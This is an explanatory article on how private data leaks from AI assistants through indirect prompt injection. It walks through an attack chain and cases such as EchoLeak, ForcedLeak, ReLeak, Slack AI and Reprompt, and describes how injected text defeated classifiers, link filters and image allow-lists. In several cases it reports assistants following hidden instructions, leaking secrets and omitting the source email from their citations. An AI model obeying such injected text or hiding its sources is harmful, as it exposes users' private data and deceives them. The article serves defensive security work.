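# How People and Display Software Carry Private Data Out of AI Assistants

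## How a model without network access can still leak data

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data to someone outside. With an AI assistant, the data are usually the user's own emails, files or past conversations, and the outsider gets them through the assistant. The assistant combines a large language model, which reads and writes text, with software that fetches documents and shows the answers. A developer can withhold every tool that contacts the outside world, so that the assistant cannot browse the web, send email or call other services. But a program still displays the assistant's answers and a person reads them, and both can reach the internet.

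An actuator is whatever turns the model's text into an action in the world, whether a display program, another service or a person. The display program, called the renderer, turns the model's text into what the user sees and may load images while doing so. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple way of marking up text in which a short code becomes a link or an image. The code for an image usually contains the picture's address rather than the picture itself, so the renderer has to fetch the picture from that address.

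### What a web address gives away

A web address, or URL, can send data to a server as well as identify it. MDN's *What is a URL?*, an introductory page for web developers, breaks a URL into parts. In the invented address `outside.example/picture?note=hello`, the domain `outside.example` identifies the server to contact, and the path `/picture` identifies an item on that server. The parameters follow the question mark and are pairs of a name and a value that the server can use before it replies. A shop might use them for a search term or a page number, but the word `hello` could be replaced with any short text, and the server would receive it whether or not it had a use for it.

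Clicking a link therefore sends the site the full address that the browser requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record those addresses in their logs. The owner of `outside.example` can then read `hello` in its logs. Some requests happen without a click. Browsers also fetch images by address, and a messaging app may fetch a link preview, the title or picture that it adds automatically when a link appears in a message. The user may not notice either request.

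Private text ends up in web addresses even without an attacker. *The Silent Spill* (2026) examined 6,094,475 addresses from public scanning services, paste sites and web archives, and identified 12,331 potential exposures of login, financial, personal or document-related information, about one address in 500. Those were accidental, but an attacker who can influence what an assistant writes can cause such exposures deliberately.

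### Instructions from a stranger

The attacker gains that influence through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or document. An AI system that reads the text then follows the instructions as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier discussion of prompt injection had concerned users who typed in their own instructions to override the developer's. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe the change as a reversal of roles, in which the user goes from attacker to victim. The change also made the attack easy to repeat, since a single poisoned page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

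Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by placing instructions in web pages that the assistant could read from the browser's sidebar. The instructions steered it, often for the rest of the conversation. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known type of prompt for evading its rules, but it followed such prompts when they were in a web page.

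Filters have improved since 2023, but they don't remove the underlying problem. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that the user's request and the text of a web page end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and that the model has no reliable way to rank the two by origin. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into a form field meant only for data. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine can treat the field as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will find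 an equally complete remedy for prompt injection.

### The chain in four steps

Suppose Hanna, who buys parts for a small manufacturer, asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read her mailbox and has no other tools. One message is from a colleague and mentions the highest price the firm will pay in a negotiation, and another is from a stranger.

1. Hostile text enters. The stranger has written a passage meant for the assistant and has hidden it from human readers. When Hanna makes her request, the assistant's software copies the text of all the morning's messages into the model's input, the stranger's included. Hanna sees an ordinary unread message in her inbox, if she looks there at all.

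2. The model combines the hostile text with private data. It processes Hanna's request, the colleague's message and the stranger's passage together, and if it follows the passage, it picks out the price. Nothing has left the firm yet. Hanna sees only the sign that the assistant is working.

3. The model writes an output. This contains the summary she wanted and, below it, the Markdown code for an image at `outside.example`, with the price among the parameters. It is still only text, and in a file that nobody opened it would do no harm. Hanna has not seen it yet.

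4. Something acts on the output. The renderer, running in Hanna's browser, processes the image code and requests the picture. The request travels from her computer to the stranger's server with the price in the address, and the server logs it. Hanna sees a correct summary, perhaps with a picture underneath.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists this route first among known exfiltration methods and notes that it needs no user interaction.

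Some steps work more reliably than others. The model may or may not follow the stranger's passage, since models do not produce the same output every time. Willison, writing in June 2025, thought there was "a very good chance" that an assistant would obey even a crude instruction on a page it was summarising, and he knew of ways to lower that chance but none to remove it. The last step is predictable, because a renderer built to load every image will do so each time.

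Brodt and colleagues describe a longer chain, dividing attacks on AI systems into seven stages that include overriding the model's safety training, planting instructions in its memory and spreading to other systems, and that end with the theft itself. They point out that the injection alone may be enough if it asks for something the model would ordinarily do. Putting a picture into an answer is such a request, so a leak like Hanna's can skip most of the stages between the injection and the theft.

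### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The programs in Hanna's case all worked normally. The assistant had permission to read her mail, and the browser had permission to load images. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler collected usage statistics, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission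 to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its customer and its owner, and no way to state which one it was using when it opened a file. He also observed that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. Something similar happened to the renderer. Loading whatever images a text contains is reasonable as long as the reader can trust the writer, but it became dangerous once the writer was a model that strangers could steer.

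Tymshare's engineers repaired their compiler by adding a way for it to declare which authority it was using, though Hardy thought the repair clumsy and argued for a different design. David C doubts that language models allow any equivalent, and calls them "inherently confusable". He advises restricting what the system around the model can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive but severe for Hanna, who asked for a single summary of the whole inbox. After reading the stranger's email, her assistant would lose its access to the colleague's message.

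Willison's own test for this danger is the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An email assistant's job gives it the first two. Hanna's assistant has no network tool, but Willison's definition of external communication is broad enough to include loading an image or even showing a link that the user might click. By that definition, the renderer provides the third, although a developer who checked only the model's list of tools would miss it.

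He lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, Anthropic and others. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That choice makes sense because vendors can change what their own display software loads, even though they can't guarantee that a model will ignore a passage written by a stranger. A link fits the trifecta less clearly than an image does, because a person may decline to click it, and how much protection that gives depends on how people behave.

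### Who or what sends the data

An AI agent is an assistant that acts through tools, and some agents have tools that make network requests. For these agents, the third and fourth steps nearly merge, because the agent's software carries out the model's request at once, before anyone has seen an answer. SecurityWeek reported one such case, ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated against ChatGPT. It also began with an email and a request for a summary, but the agent then contacted the attacker's address itself, so the data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's machine.

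Who can stop the request depends on where it starts. Hanna's browser sends the request in her case, so the makers of the display software can prevent it, and her employer could in principle see it on the company's network. With ShadowLeak, neither the user's browser nor the employer's network was involved in the transfer, so OpenAI had to stop it.

An agent whose tools reach only the user can still leak data when software displays its output. Willison's weblog collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened an email, displaying it sent the data out.

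An attack that works through display software alone is called zero-click because it needs no action from the victim beyond normal use. The best-known example is *EchoLeak* (2025), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a one-click attack, the model writes a link instead of an image, and the data leave only when the user clicks it. Greshake and colleagues showed the elements of a one-click attack in 2023. In one test, Bing Chat, following injected instructions, got a researcher posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then urged him to open a link built from it. Markdown suits this kind of attack because a link's visible text can differ from its address.

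The same link can enable a zero-click or a one-click attack, depending on the settings of the app that displays it. The security company PromptArmor points out that a messaging app with link previews switched on fetches the address by itself, whereas with previews off the user would typically have to click. A developer therefore cannot tell which kind of attack it is from the model's output alone.

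"Human in the loop" usually refers to a design where someone must confirm an action before the system carries it out, typically in an approval dialog. A person who clicks in this way does not have that role. If Hanna's summary ended with a link, she would take it for further reading, and no dialog would tell her that following it would send the price to a stranger.

The remaining route is through a user who copies a command or piece of advice from the model into another program, such as the terminal, a window where people type commands for the computer to execute. The command then runs with the user's own permissions. Blocking images and links in the assistant's display doesn't prevent this, because the harmful action happens in a different program. Greshake and colleagues warned that a curious developer might run a malicious suggestion from a code-completion tool because they place some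 trust in the tool. They did not test whether developers would do so. They tested only whether text planted in a software package could alter GitHub Copilot's suggestions, and found that it could, though much less effectively inside larger programs. Copying a command takes more effort than clicking a link and gives the user more time to reconsider, but it can do more damage, because a command can change or delete files as well as send them.

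## When display software sends the data by loading an image or preview

Hanna's assistant leaked her firm's price limit because her browser loaded a picture. Researchers first described this kind of leak in April 2023. Within months, Microsoft had adopted a list of the sites from which the assistant's page may load images, which became a common remedy. In December 2026, a research team was still reporting new zero-click leaks from Microsoft's office assistant. The remedy can fail because a site on the list can still pass data to an outsider.

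### Why showing a picture sends a request

The browser requests each image immediately, without asking the user, because a web page can contain dozens of images and nobody would want to approve each one. The server must receive the image's address before it can respond, so any data in the address have already arrived by the time the image appears or fails to appear.

The attack therefore works no matter what the server sends back. The server can return a single-pixel image, which is practically invisible, or nothing at all, in which case the browser may show a broken-image symbol. Broken images are common, and few people would take one as a sign of theft.

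Website owners can use a content security policy to tell the browser which sites it may load images and other content from. For images, the policy contains an allow-list, a list of the only sites or addresses the browser may contact. The browser checks each image address against the list before making the request, and sends nothing if the site isn't listed. The policy has an advantage over filters that look for hostile text because it works the same way however cleverly the attacker wrote the email and whether or not the user is paying attention. But the browser checks only where the request goes first. It doesn't check whether the rest of the address contains private data, and it can't control what the listed site does next.

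### The first reports, in 2023

Roman Samoilenko published the first of these reports, on ChatGPT, in April 2023. He had noticed that ChatGPT displayed Markdown images, and that an image's address could carry text from the chat to whoever hosted the image, as Willison explained at the time in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Samoilenko's attack used a one-pixel image. The hostile instructions came from a website that added them to any text a visitor copied. The victim had to paste them into ChatGPT without noticing, but the data was then sent automatically.

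Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that this last condition was unnecessary. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, so an attacker could put the instructions there. In his blog report, Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger points out that a reader's comment or an advertisement would be enough to steal other data from the same page. His demonstration sent out a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. The injected text took effect immediately, but he delayed the image by a couple of exchanges to show how fully the attacker controlled the conversation. The delay would also give the user little reason to connect the image with the page that caused it.

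Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix in place. His earlier tests no longer worked, and he found a new content security policy that let the browser load images in Bing Chat from only four trusted Bing addresses. Microsoft couldn't ban all images because Bing Chat had to display the pictures it created on request. Embrace The Red describes the policy as only part of the fix, since Microsoft hadn't given Rehberger the full details. At that point OpenAI had not yet fixed the same flaw in ChatGPT, though it later began checking addresses before its software loads them.

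### EchoLeak and the failure of several protections at once

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, had access to much more private data than Bing Chat. When an employee asks it a question, it searches that person's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts whatever seems relevant into the model's input. Only employees can ask it questions, but an outsider can get text into that input by emailing one of them, because the search may pick up the email.

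Aim Labs, the research group of the security startup Aim Security, built a working attack on this arrangement in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. The group's head describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The victim did not have to open the email, only ask Copilot a work question that caused it to retrieve the message. The researchers wrote the message to suit a range of ordinary office questions. The attacker didn't need to know what was in the firm's files, because the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive material. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had just retrieved.

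Microsoft had given Copilot a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from the model. The researchers' email got past it because its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. Ravia thinks such messages are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier. Detection is even harder in an office inbox because a large share of legitimate business email also consists of instructions.

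The next protection was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answer before the user could see them. But Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them, so an outside link could get through. This was enough for an attack that needed one click from the user. The filter missed images written in the same ways, which would have made the click unnecessary, but Copilot's web page also had a content security policy, and the attacker's site was not on the policy's list of allowed sites.

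The version of the list that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and 11 of those cover every address under a given domain. The researchers searched the listed services for one that would fetch content from another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams sent a request to the attacker's address with the private data in it.

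The browser enforced the policy exactly, but the policy didn't cover what Teams might do with a request. Routing the request through Teams also made the leak harder to spot, because an employer watching its own network would have seen a browser contacting Teams, which happens all day in a firm that uses Microsoft's software.

Copilot normally shows which documents an answer draws on, which could have revealed the email. The researchers wrote in the email that it should not be mentioned, and Copilot left it out. According to the case study *EchoLeak*, by two researchers at George Washington University, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

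#### How new it was

Goldman (2025), in the Fortune report *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. If "zero-click" means only that the user clicks nothing, this seems to conflict with Rehberger's report, in which the image also loaded without a click. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the hostile page or document, or gave the attacker only a restricted set of data. The Bing Chat attack fits that description because the user had to be chatting with Bing Chat on the poisoned page. With EchoLeak, the attacker chose the victim, sent an email and waited, and the data could come from anywhere the employee had access to.

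The case study's full title calls the attack "real-world" in the sense that the researchers targeted a live commercial product. By the study's figures, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product by mid-2024, but nobody has reported a theft from any of them. Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against customers. Victims would have noticed nothing, so the lack of reports from them proves little. Microsoft was better placed to detect a theft because the stolen data would have passed through its own service.

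#### The repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak*, Microsoft made initial repairs in April and completed the fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June, the same day it received an advisory as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

The case study describes some of the changes. Copilot began removing embedded images, and the type of link the filter had missed, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. The second measure is more thorough, since a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives, but it makes the assistant less useful. Hanna, for example, mostly wants summaries of offers from her suppliers, who are all outside her firm.

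*EchoLeak* argues that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text in the model's input could have blocked the attack. It suggests, for example, putting labels around outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them. This would probably help, but it isn't a hard separation, because the labels are also text and the model may still ignore them.

Ravia draws a different lesson and proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is close to Hardy's confused deputy, with the outside email as the customer and Copilot as the compiler. Ravia wants a narrower name because a precise description of stack overflows, one family of memory errors, made it possible to build a specific defence against them. The analogy is only partly convincing.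 A program can check whether a protected value in memory has changed, but an email that refers to internal data may be legitimate, such as a supplier's request for the latest drawings. Aim also had a commercial interest in the term, since it had developed a product to detect such violations.

### Other trusted sites that became the way out

In September 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The hostile text arrived through a web form that businesses use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent's answer included an image whose address carried customer data. Salesforce's content security policy allowed the image because its list of permitted sites included a domain that had once belonged to Salesforce.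 The domain's registration had lapsed, and Noma's researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

In January 2026, PromptArmor reported another version in Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant. Asking for a summary of recent mail could expose the contents of other messages in the inbox. Superhuman's policy allowed images from the Google site that hosts documents and forms. Anyone could create a form there and collect what people submitted, and an image request could serve as a submission. The attack therefore did not require Google to lose control of the site or the site to forward anything. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

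EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and Superhuman differ in who controlled the trusted site. In EchoLeak, Microsoft ran the trusted Teams service itself and could change how it behaved. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce trusted a domain that was a reasonable choice when it was added but became dangerous when its registration wasn't renewed. Superhuman trusted a reputable company's site, but a reputable owner doesn't make a site safe if strangers can receive data there.

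A vendor that relies on a content security policy therefore has to know a good deal about every entry on it and keep checking them. That is a lot of work with 29 entries, some of which cover whole families of addresses. The four addresses in the 2023 policy for Bing Chat would have been far easier to review, but one unsuitable entry is enough to make even a short list unsafe.

### The same fault in other display software

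Some products had no effective restriction on images. HuggingChat is Hugging Face's app for chatting with AI models. In PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, a user uploads a file of quarterly financial results and adds a web page of customer reviews that contains hidden instructions. The user asks how to win back a customer who left a bad review, and the model replies that it needs to provide a visual of the quarterly figures. The browser then requests a one-pixel image from the attacker's server, and the request includes the revenue and costs.

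This demonstration required more of the user than EchoLeak did, since the user had to add the poisoned page to the chat, though that is the feature's intended use. PromptArmor told Hugging Face about the flaw on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after getting no response from the security team. It recommended that the app adopt a strong content security policy and display outside images only after the user has seen the full address and approved. The policy is the stronger protection because it would block the request automatically, whereas the approval step would rely on the user to recognise private data inside a long web address.

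#### Link previews

Messaging apps have a similar problem. People increasingly talk to agents through apps such as Slack and Telegram, which show the agent's reply as an ordinary message and may preview any link in it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* tested this with OpenClaw, an agent available in several messaging apps, and found that OpenClaw was exposed in Telegram with the default settings.

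Link previews, like images, made sense when people wrote the messages, because a person who shares a link has usually chosen it and wants others to see what it leads to. A filter that removes images from the agent's replies would not stop a preview from sending the data, because the message contains only a link.

PromptArmor's fix for OpenClaw is a setting that turns off previews in Telegram. After changing it, the testers found that data was no longer sent. The link remains, so clicking it would still send the data. PromptArmor says messaging companies should let developers control previews, ideally for individual chats, and agent developers should use that control. Neither can solve the problem alone, since the developer doesn't run the preview service and the messaging company may not know that a language model wrote the message. PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test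 their own combination of agent and app.

#### Emails from the user's own agent

In May 2026, emails that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent sent to its own user could leak data through outside images, even though the emails themselves never left the firm. This is another example of a reasonable assumption that failed. Approval for outgoing email is meant to stop data from reaching strangers, so a message to the user's own inbox doesn't seem to need it. The attack counts as zero-click because opening a message from one's own assistant is normal use.

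Willison (2026) points out that even a short text leaked through an image address could expose a whole document. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a further login, and an attacker who obtained one could download the file. Vendors therefore can't rely on short addresses to limit the damage.

#### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its shared-document program, Confluence. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sends tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's website. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the transfer.

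The main leak in this case came through Rovo's tool for opening web addresses, not through display software. The tool had no protection against opening an address that the agent had just composed. An administrator could not have prevented the leak by switching off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting left the tool in place. PromptArmor names image display as a second route, since Rovo also displays Markdown images from the model's answers. It did not demonstrate a leak from Rovo that way, but cites its earlier reports on image leaks in products from OpenAI, Superhuman, Hugging Face and Writer. The evidence for the image route in Rovo is therefore weaker than for the tool, although the number of earlier cases makes it plausible.

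PromptArmor reported both problems to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and opened a case, but did not reply to follow-up messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. A fix would have to cover both routes, because the demonstrated attack would still work if Atlassian blocked images but left the tool unchanged.

### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak. Cato Networks had by then bought Aim Security, and the researchers worked as Cato AI Labs. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and all got past Microsoft's protections against injected instructions. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted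 by Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

One of the attacks, CVE-2026-124115, closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and the browser loaded the image from a Microsoft service that its policy allowed. This time the service was Bing, which then made its own request to the attacker's server. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, identifies a gap between the browser's policy and how the server handled requests, since the policy covered loading the image but not what the service did afterwards. Cato confirmed the leak by finding text from an internal email in the receiving server's logs.

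Bing was on Copilot's list of trusted image sites at the time of EchoLeak. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian-language report, that Bing had also already been used to send data out in SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that needed a click. The Next Web likewise puts SearchLeak and EchoLeak in the same class of bug. So each repair may have closed the route that researchers reported, but Copilot's safety still depended on no other listed service forwarding requests.

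The second attack, CVE-2026-124132, is the more important addition because it took place outside the chat. Copilot can create documents and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, and the injected instructions caused it to save a file containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's servers requested that address between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file or clicked the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Tamilselvan reports that the timing and technical details of the requests were consistent with an automatic inspection of links. If so, the inspection itself sent the data.

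The actuator may be something the user never sees. If the assistant had also saved a file, the price could still leak even if Hanna closed her browser as soon as the summary appeared. A content security policy on the chat page couldn't prevent this, because the browser plays no part in the request, and reading every answer carefully wouldn't prevent it either. The fix has to be made in the service that processes the files.

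The remaining attack, CVE-2026-78501, exploited a failure in the network isolation of the environment where Copilot runs code, and involved no display.

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code environment on 17 September, the processing of saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, all on its own servers. The image flaw took about three months to fix, compared with just over two for Bing Chat in 2023 and roughly four for EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers. It judged Microsoft's progress harshly, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells protection for AI systems. However, EchoLeak's forwarding fault did recur through another Microsoft service, which supports Cato's judgement.

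Finding such faults is also getting easier. In 2025 Ravia described searching the services on Microsoft's list as "tedious digging". According to Antipov, the ReLeak researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Vendors can use agents the same way to examine their own allow-lists and background services before an outsider does.

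## When a person clicks a link

A vendor can block images from outside sites without making the assistant much less useful. Links are harder to restrict because people use them to reach sites the vendor doesn't control. A link also seems to give the user a chance to prevent the leak by not clicking, unlike an image or preview that loads automatically.

Published attacks have used the click in two ways. In one, the user clicks a link in the assistant's answer, and the click sends private data to the attacker. In the other, the attacker sends the user a link to a genuine assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, with a request in the address. When the user clicks it, the assistant carries out the request as if the user had typed it. A user who checked this link for secrets before clicking would find none, because the assistant hasn't looked for any private data yet.

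### Links in the assistant's answer

Slack is a workplace messaging service where people talk in channels, some private and others open to everyone in the organisation's workspace. In August 2024 its assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching the user's private channels and all the public ones, including those the user had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how another member of the workspace could exploit this.

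In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, a kind of password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted instructions there. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it combined the two messages into what looked like an error message, with a link for signing in again. The link led to the attacker's site and had the key in its address, so the developer's click sent the key to the attacker. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, called the attack "a little hard to follow", perhaps because the attacker never saw the private channel and didn't need to know the key.

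Slack AI normally cites the messages behind an answer, but here it cited only the developer's own channel. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, a user asked for a summary of someone's messages and got a link to a fraudulent site. Slack AI cited the attacker's channel in that case, so citations could reveal an attack, but not reliably.

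PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that all members of a workspace were meant to be able to search its public channels. That was true but irrelevant, since the key came from a private channel. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack announced a patch on 21 August, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Slack's owner, Salesforce, said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

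Salesforce also stressed that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, which rules out most strangers. PromptArmor thought this limit might not last, because Slack AI had begun searching uploaded files on 14 August and a user might upload a poisoned document from outside the workspace. PromptArmor considered such an attack highly likely to work but had not tested it.

#### Why the link looks safe

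Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get the victim to click a link or reveal a password. People learn to spot them by asking whether they know the sender, whether they expected the message and whether it pressures them. These questions don't help much with a link in an assistant's answer. The user's own assistant wrote the answer, in its usual style and in an app the user works with every day. The user had just asked a question, so they expected an answer, and the model wrote one that fits. Slack AI's request to sign in again would hardly have surprised a developer who was looking for a key.

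An employer's email system can label messages from outside the firm, but an assistant's answer may blend text from colleagues and strangers into a single paragraph. Citations are supposed to show where the text came from, but in the Slack demonstration they pointed the developer to a trustworthy source instead of the attacker's message.

The remaining clue was the link's address, which a user on a computer can see by holding the pointer over the link. PromptArmor's screenshot shows both the attacker's domain and the key in the address. This information could have prevented the leak, but the developer would have had to check a link that gave no other cause for suspicion and know which domain the real sign-in page used. The key was a weaker clue than it sounds, because legitimate sign-in links often contain long strings of random characters too.

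The domain is a less useful clue when the user expects to visit an outside site. Hanna's summary of her suppliers' offers might end with a link to a price list, and she might not know the supplier's real domain. Her only clue would then be her firm's price limit in the address, which she would see only if she read to the end.

#### Gemini and Copilot Chat

A product can treat images and links differently. The software security company Checkmarx examined two assistants in autumn 2025 and described its findings in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. Google's Gemini did not display images from outside addresses, which prevented leaks like EchoLeak. It still displayed outside links, so an attacker could get the data if the user clicked one.

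Google uses its Safe Browsing service to recognise dangerous sites and removes links to them from Gemini's answers. But a site has to be identified as dangerous first, so links to new ones can get through. An allow-list would block new sites as well, but an assistant that could link only to approved sites would be a poor research tool.

Checkmarx reported the problem to Google on 5 October 2025, and four days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its written reply, Google instead said the risk wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. The status doesn't support that reason, because a problem can be serious even if fixing it is infeasible. Checkmarx accepted that a fix might not be feasible, but argued that users should then get a warning about the risk.

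Checkmarx demonstrated a zero-click leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in which an image request carried an API key out of a developer's working environment. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It said the attack required several non-default user actions, did not work reliably and came with warnings, though it asked its engineers to look at making the behaviour more transparent. Checkmarx concluded that Microsoft was unlikely to fix the one-click version if it didn't consider the zero-click version a vulnerability. That is a reasonable guess about Microsoft's policy, but Checkmarx demonstrated only the zero-click version.

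### Links that open the assistant

Many assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a website or a colleague can share a link that opens the assistant with the question already filled in. The feature is fairly harmless if the assistant waits for the user to send the question. If it starts answering immediately, whoever wrote the link can give it instructions, and the assistant carries them out with the access of the person who clicked.

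The security company Varonis calls this "parameter-to-prompt injection". Unlike indirect prompt injection, which places text in a document the assistant reads, it places text where the user's words belong, so a model that ignored every instruction in emails and web pages could still follow it. But the vendor's software can detect that the text came from a link and hold it back until the user approves, which is much easier than getting a model to recognise hostile text in a document.

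Varonis found four such flaws, three in Microsoft's assistants and one in Atlassian's Rovo. It described the first in *Reprompt* (2026), and its researcher Dolev Taler described the second in *SearchLeak* (2026). *RovoBlast* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026) followed in August.

| Attack and product | Data within reach | What the victim did and saw | Fixed | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Name, location, recently used files, past conversations | Clicked a genuine Microsoft link, which opened Copilot; closing it did not stop the theft | By 13 January 2026 | None |
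| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Work email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Clicked a genuine Microsoft link; saw Copilot "thinking", then perhaps an odd answer | By 4 June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Email, files and calendars in connected apps; past chats and saved memories | Clicked a genuine Copilot link; the request ran as the page loaded, with no confirmation | 18 August 2026 | None |
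| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365 | Clicked a genuine Atlassian link; the text appeared in Rovo's chat, with no warning or confirmation | 8 July 2026 | No statement either way |

#### Reprompt

Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Windows and its Edge browser, but not the version it sells to companies. The theft succeeded because Copilot's protection against leaking data covered only its first web request.

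After the click, the attacker's server kept sending new instructions based on Copilot's previous answers. For example, it could request the user's location and then a summary of their last conversation. Even a user who read the whole link could not have known what the attacker would eventually take, because these later instructions weren't in it. Closing the chat didn't stop the attack, because the user's Copilot session remained active.

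Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) says there was no evidence of real attacks at that time.

#### SearchLeak

SearchLeak targeted the search function of the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler writes that Varonis was surprised that the same kind of link worked there, since business products are supposed to have extra protections. The attack combined three faults: Copilot acted on the text in the link, the browser loaded an image before Microsoft's software had made the image's code harmless, and Bing forwarded the request.

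The victim's click started the search, and the display software sent out the result by automatically loading an image. In the demonstration, the result was the subject line of an email, which contained a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes, and password-reset links, often remain valid for several minutes. An attacker who acted quickly could therefore use even one leaked line to get into other accounts.

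Microsoft published its notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. By then the company had fully dealt with the flaw on its own servers, and the notice listed no known exploitation.

#### CoSnitch

With CoSnitch, Varonis returned to Copilot Personal. Varonis reports that a link could normally fill in a question, but the user still had to press Enter to send it. An undocumented setting removed that step. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why a question could not be sent automatically.

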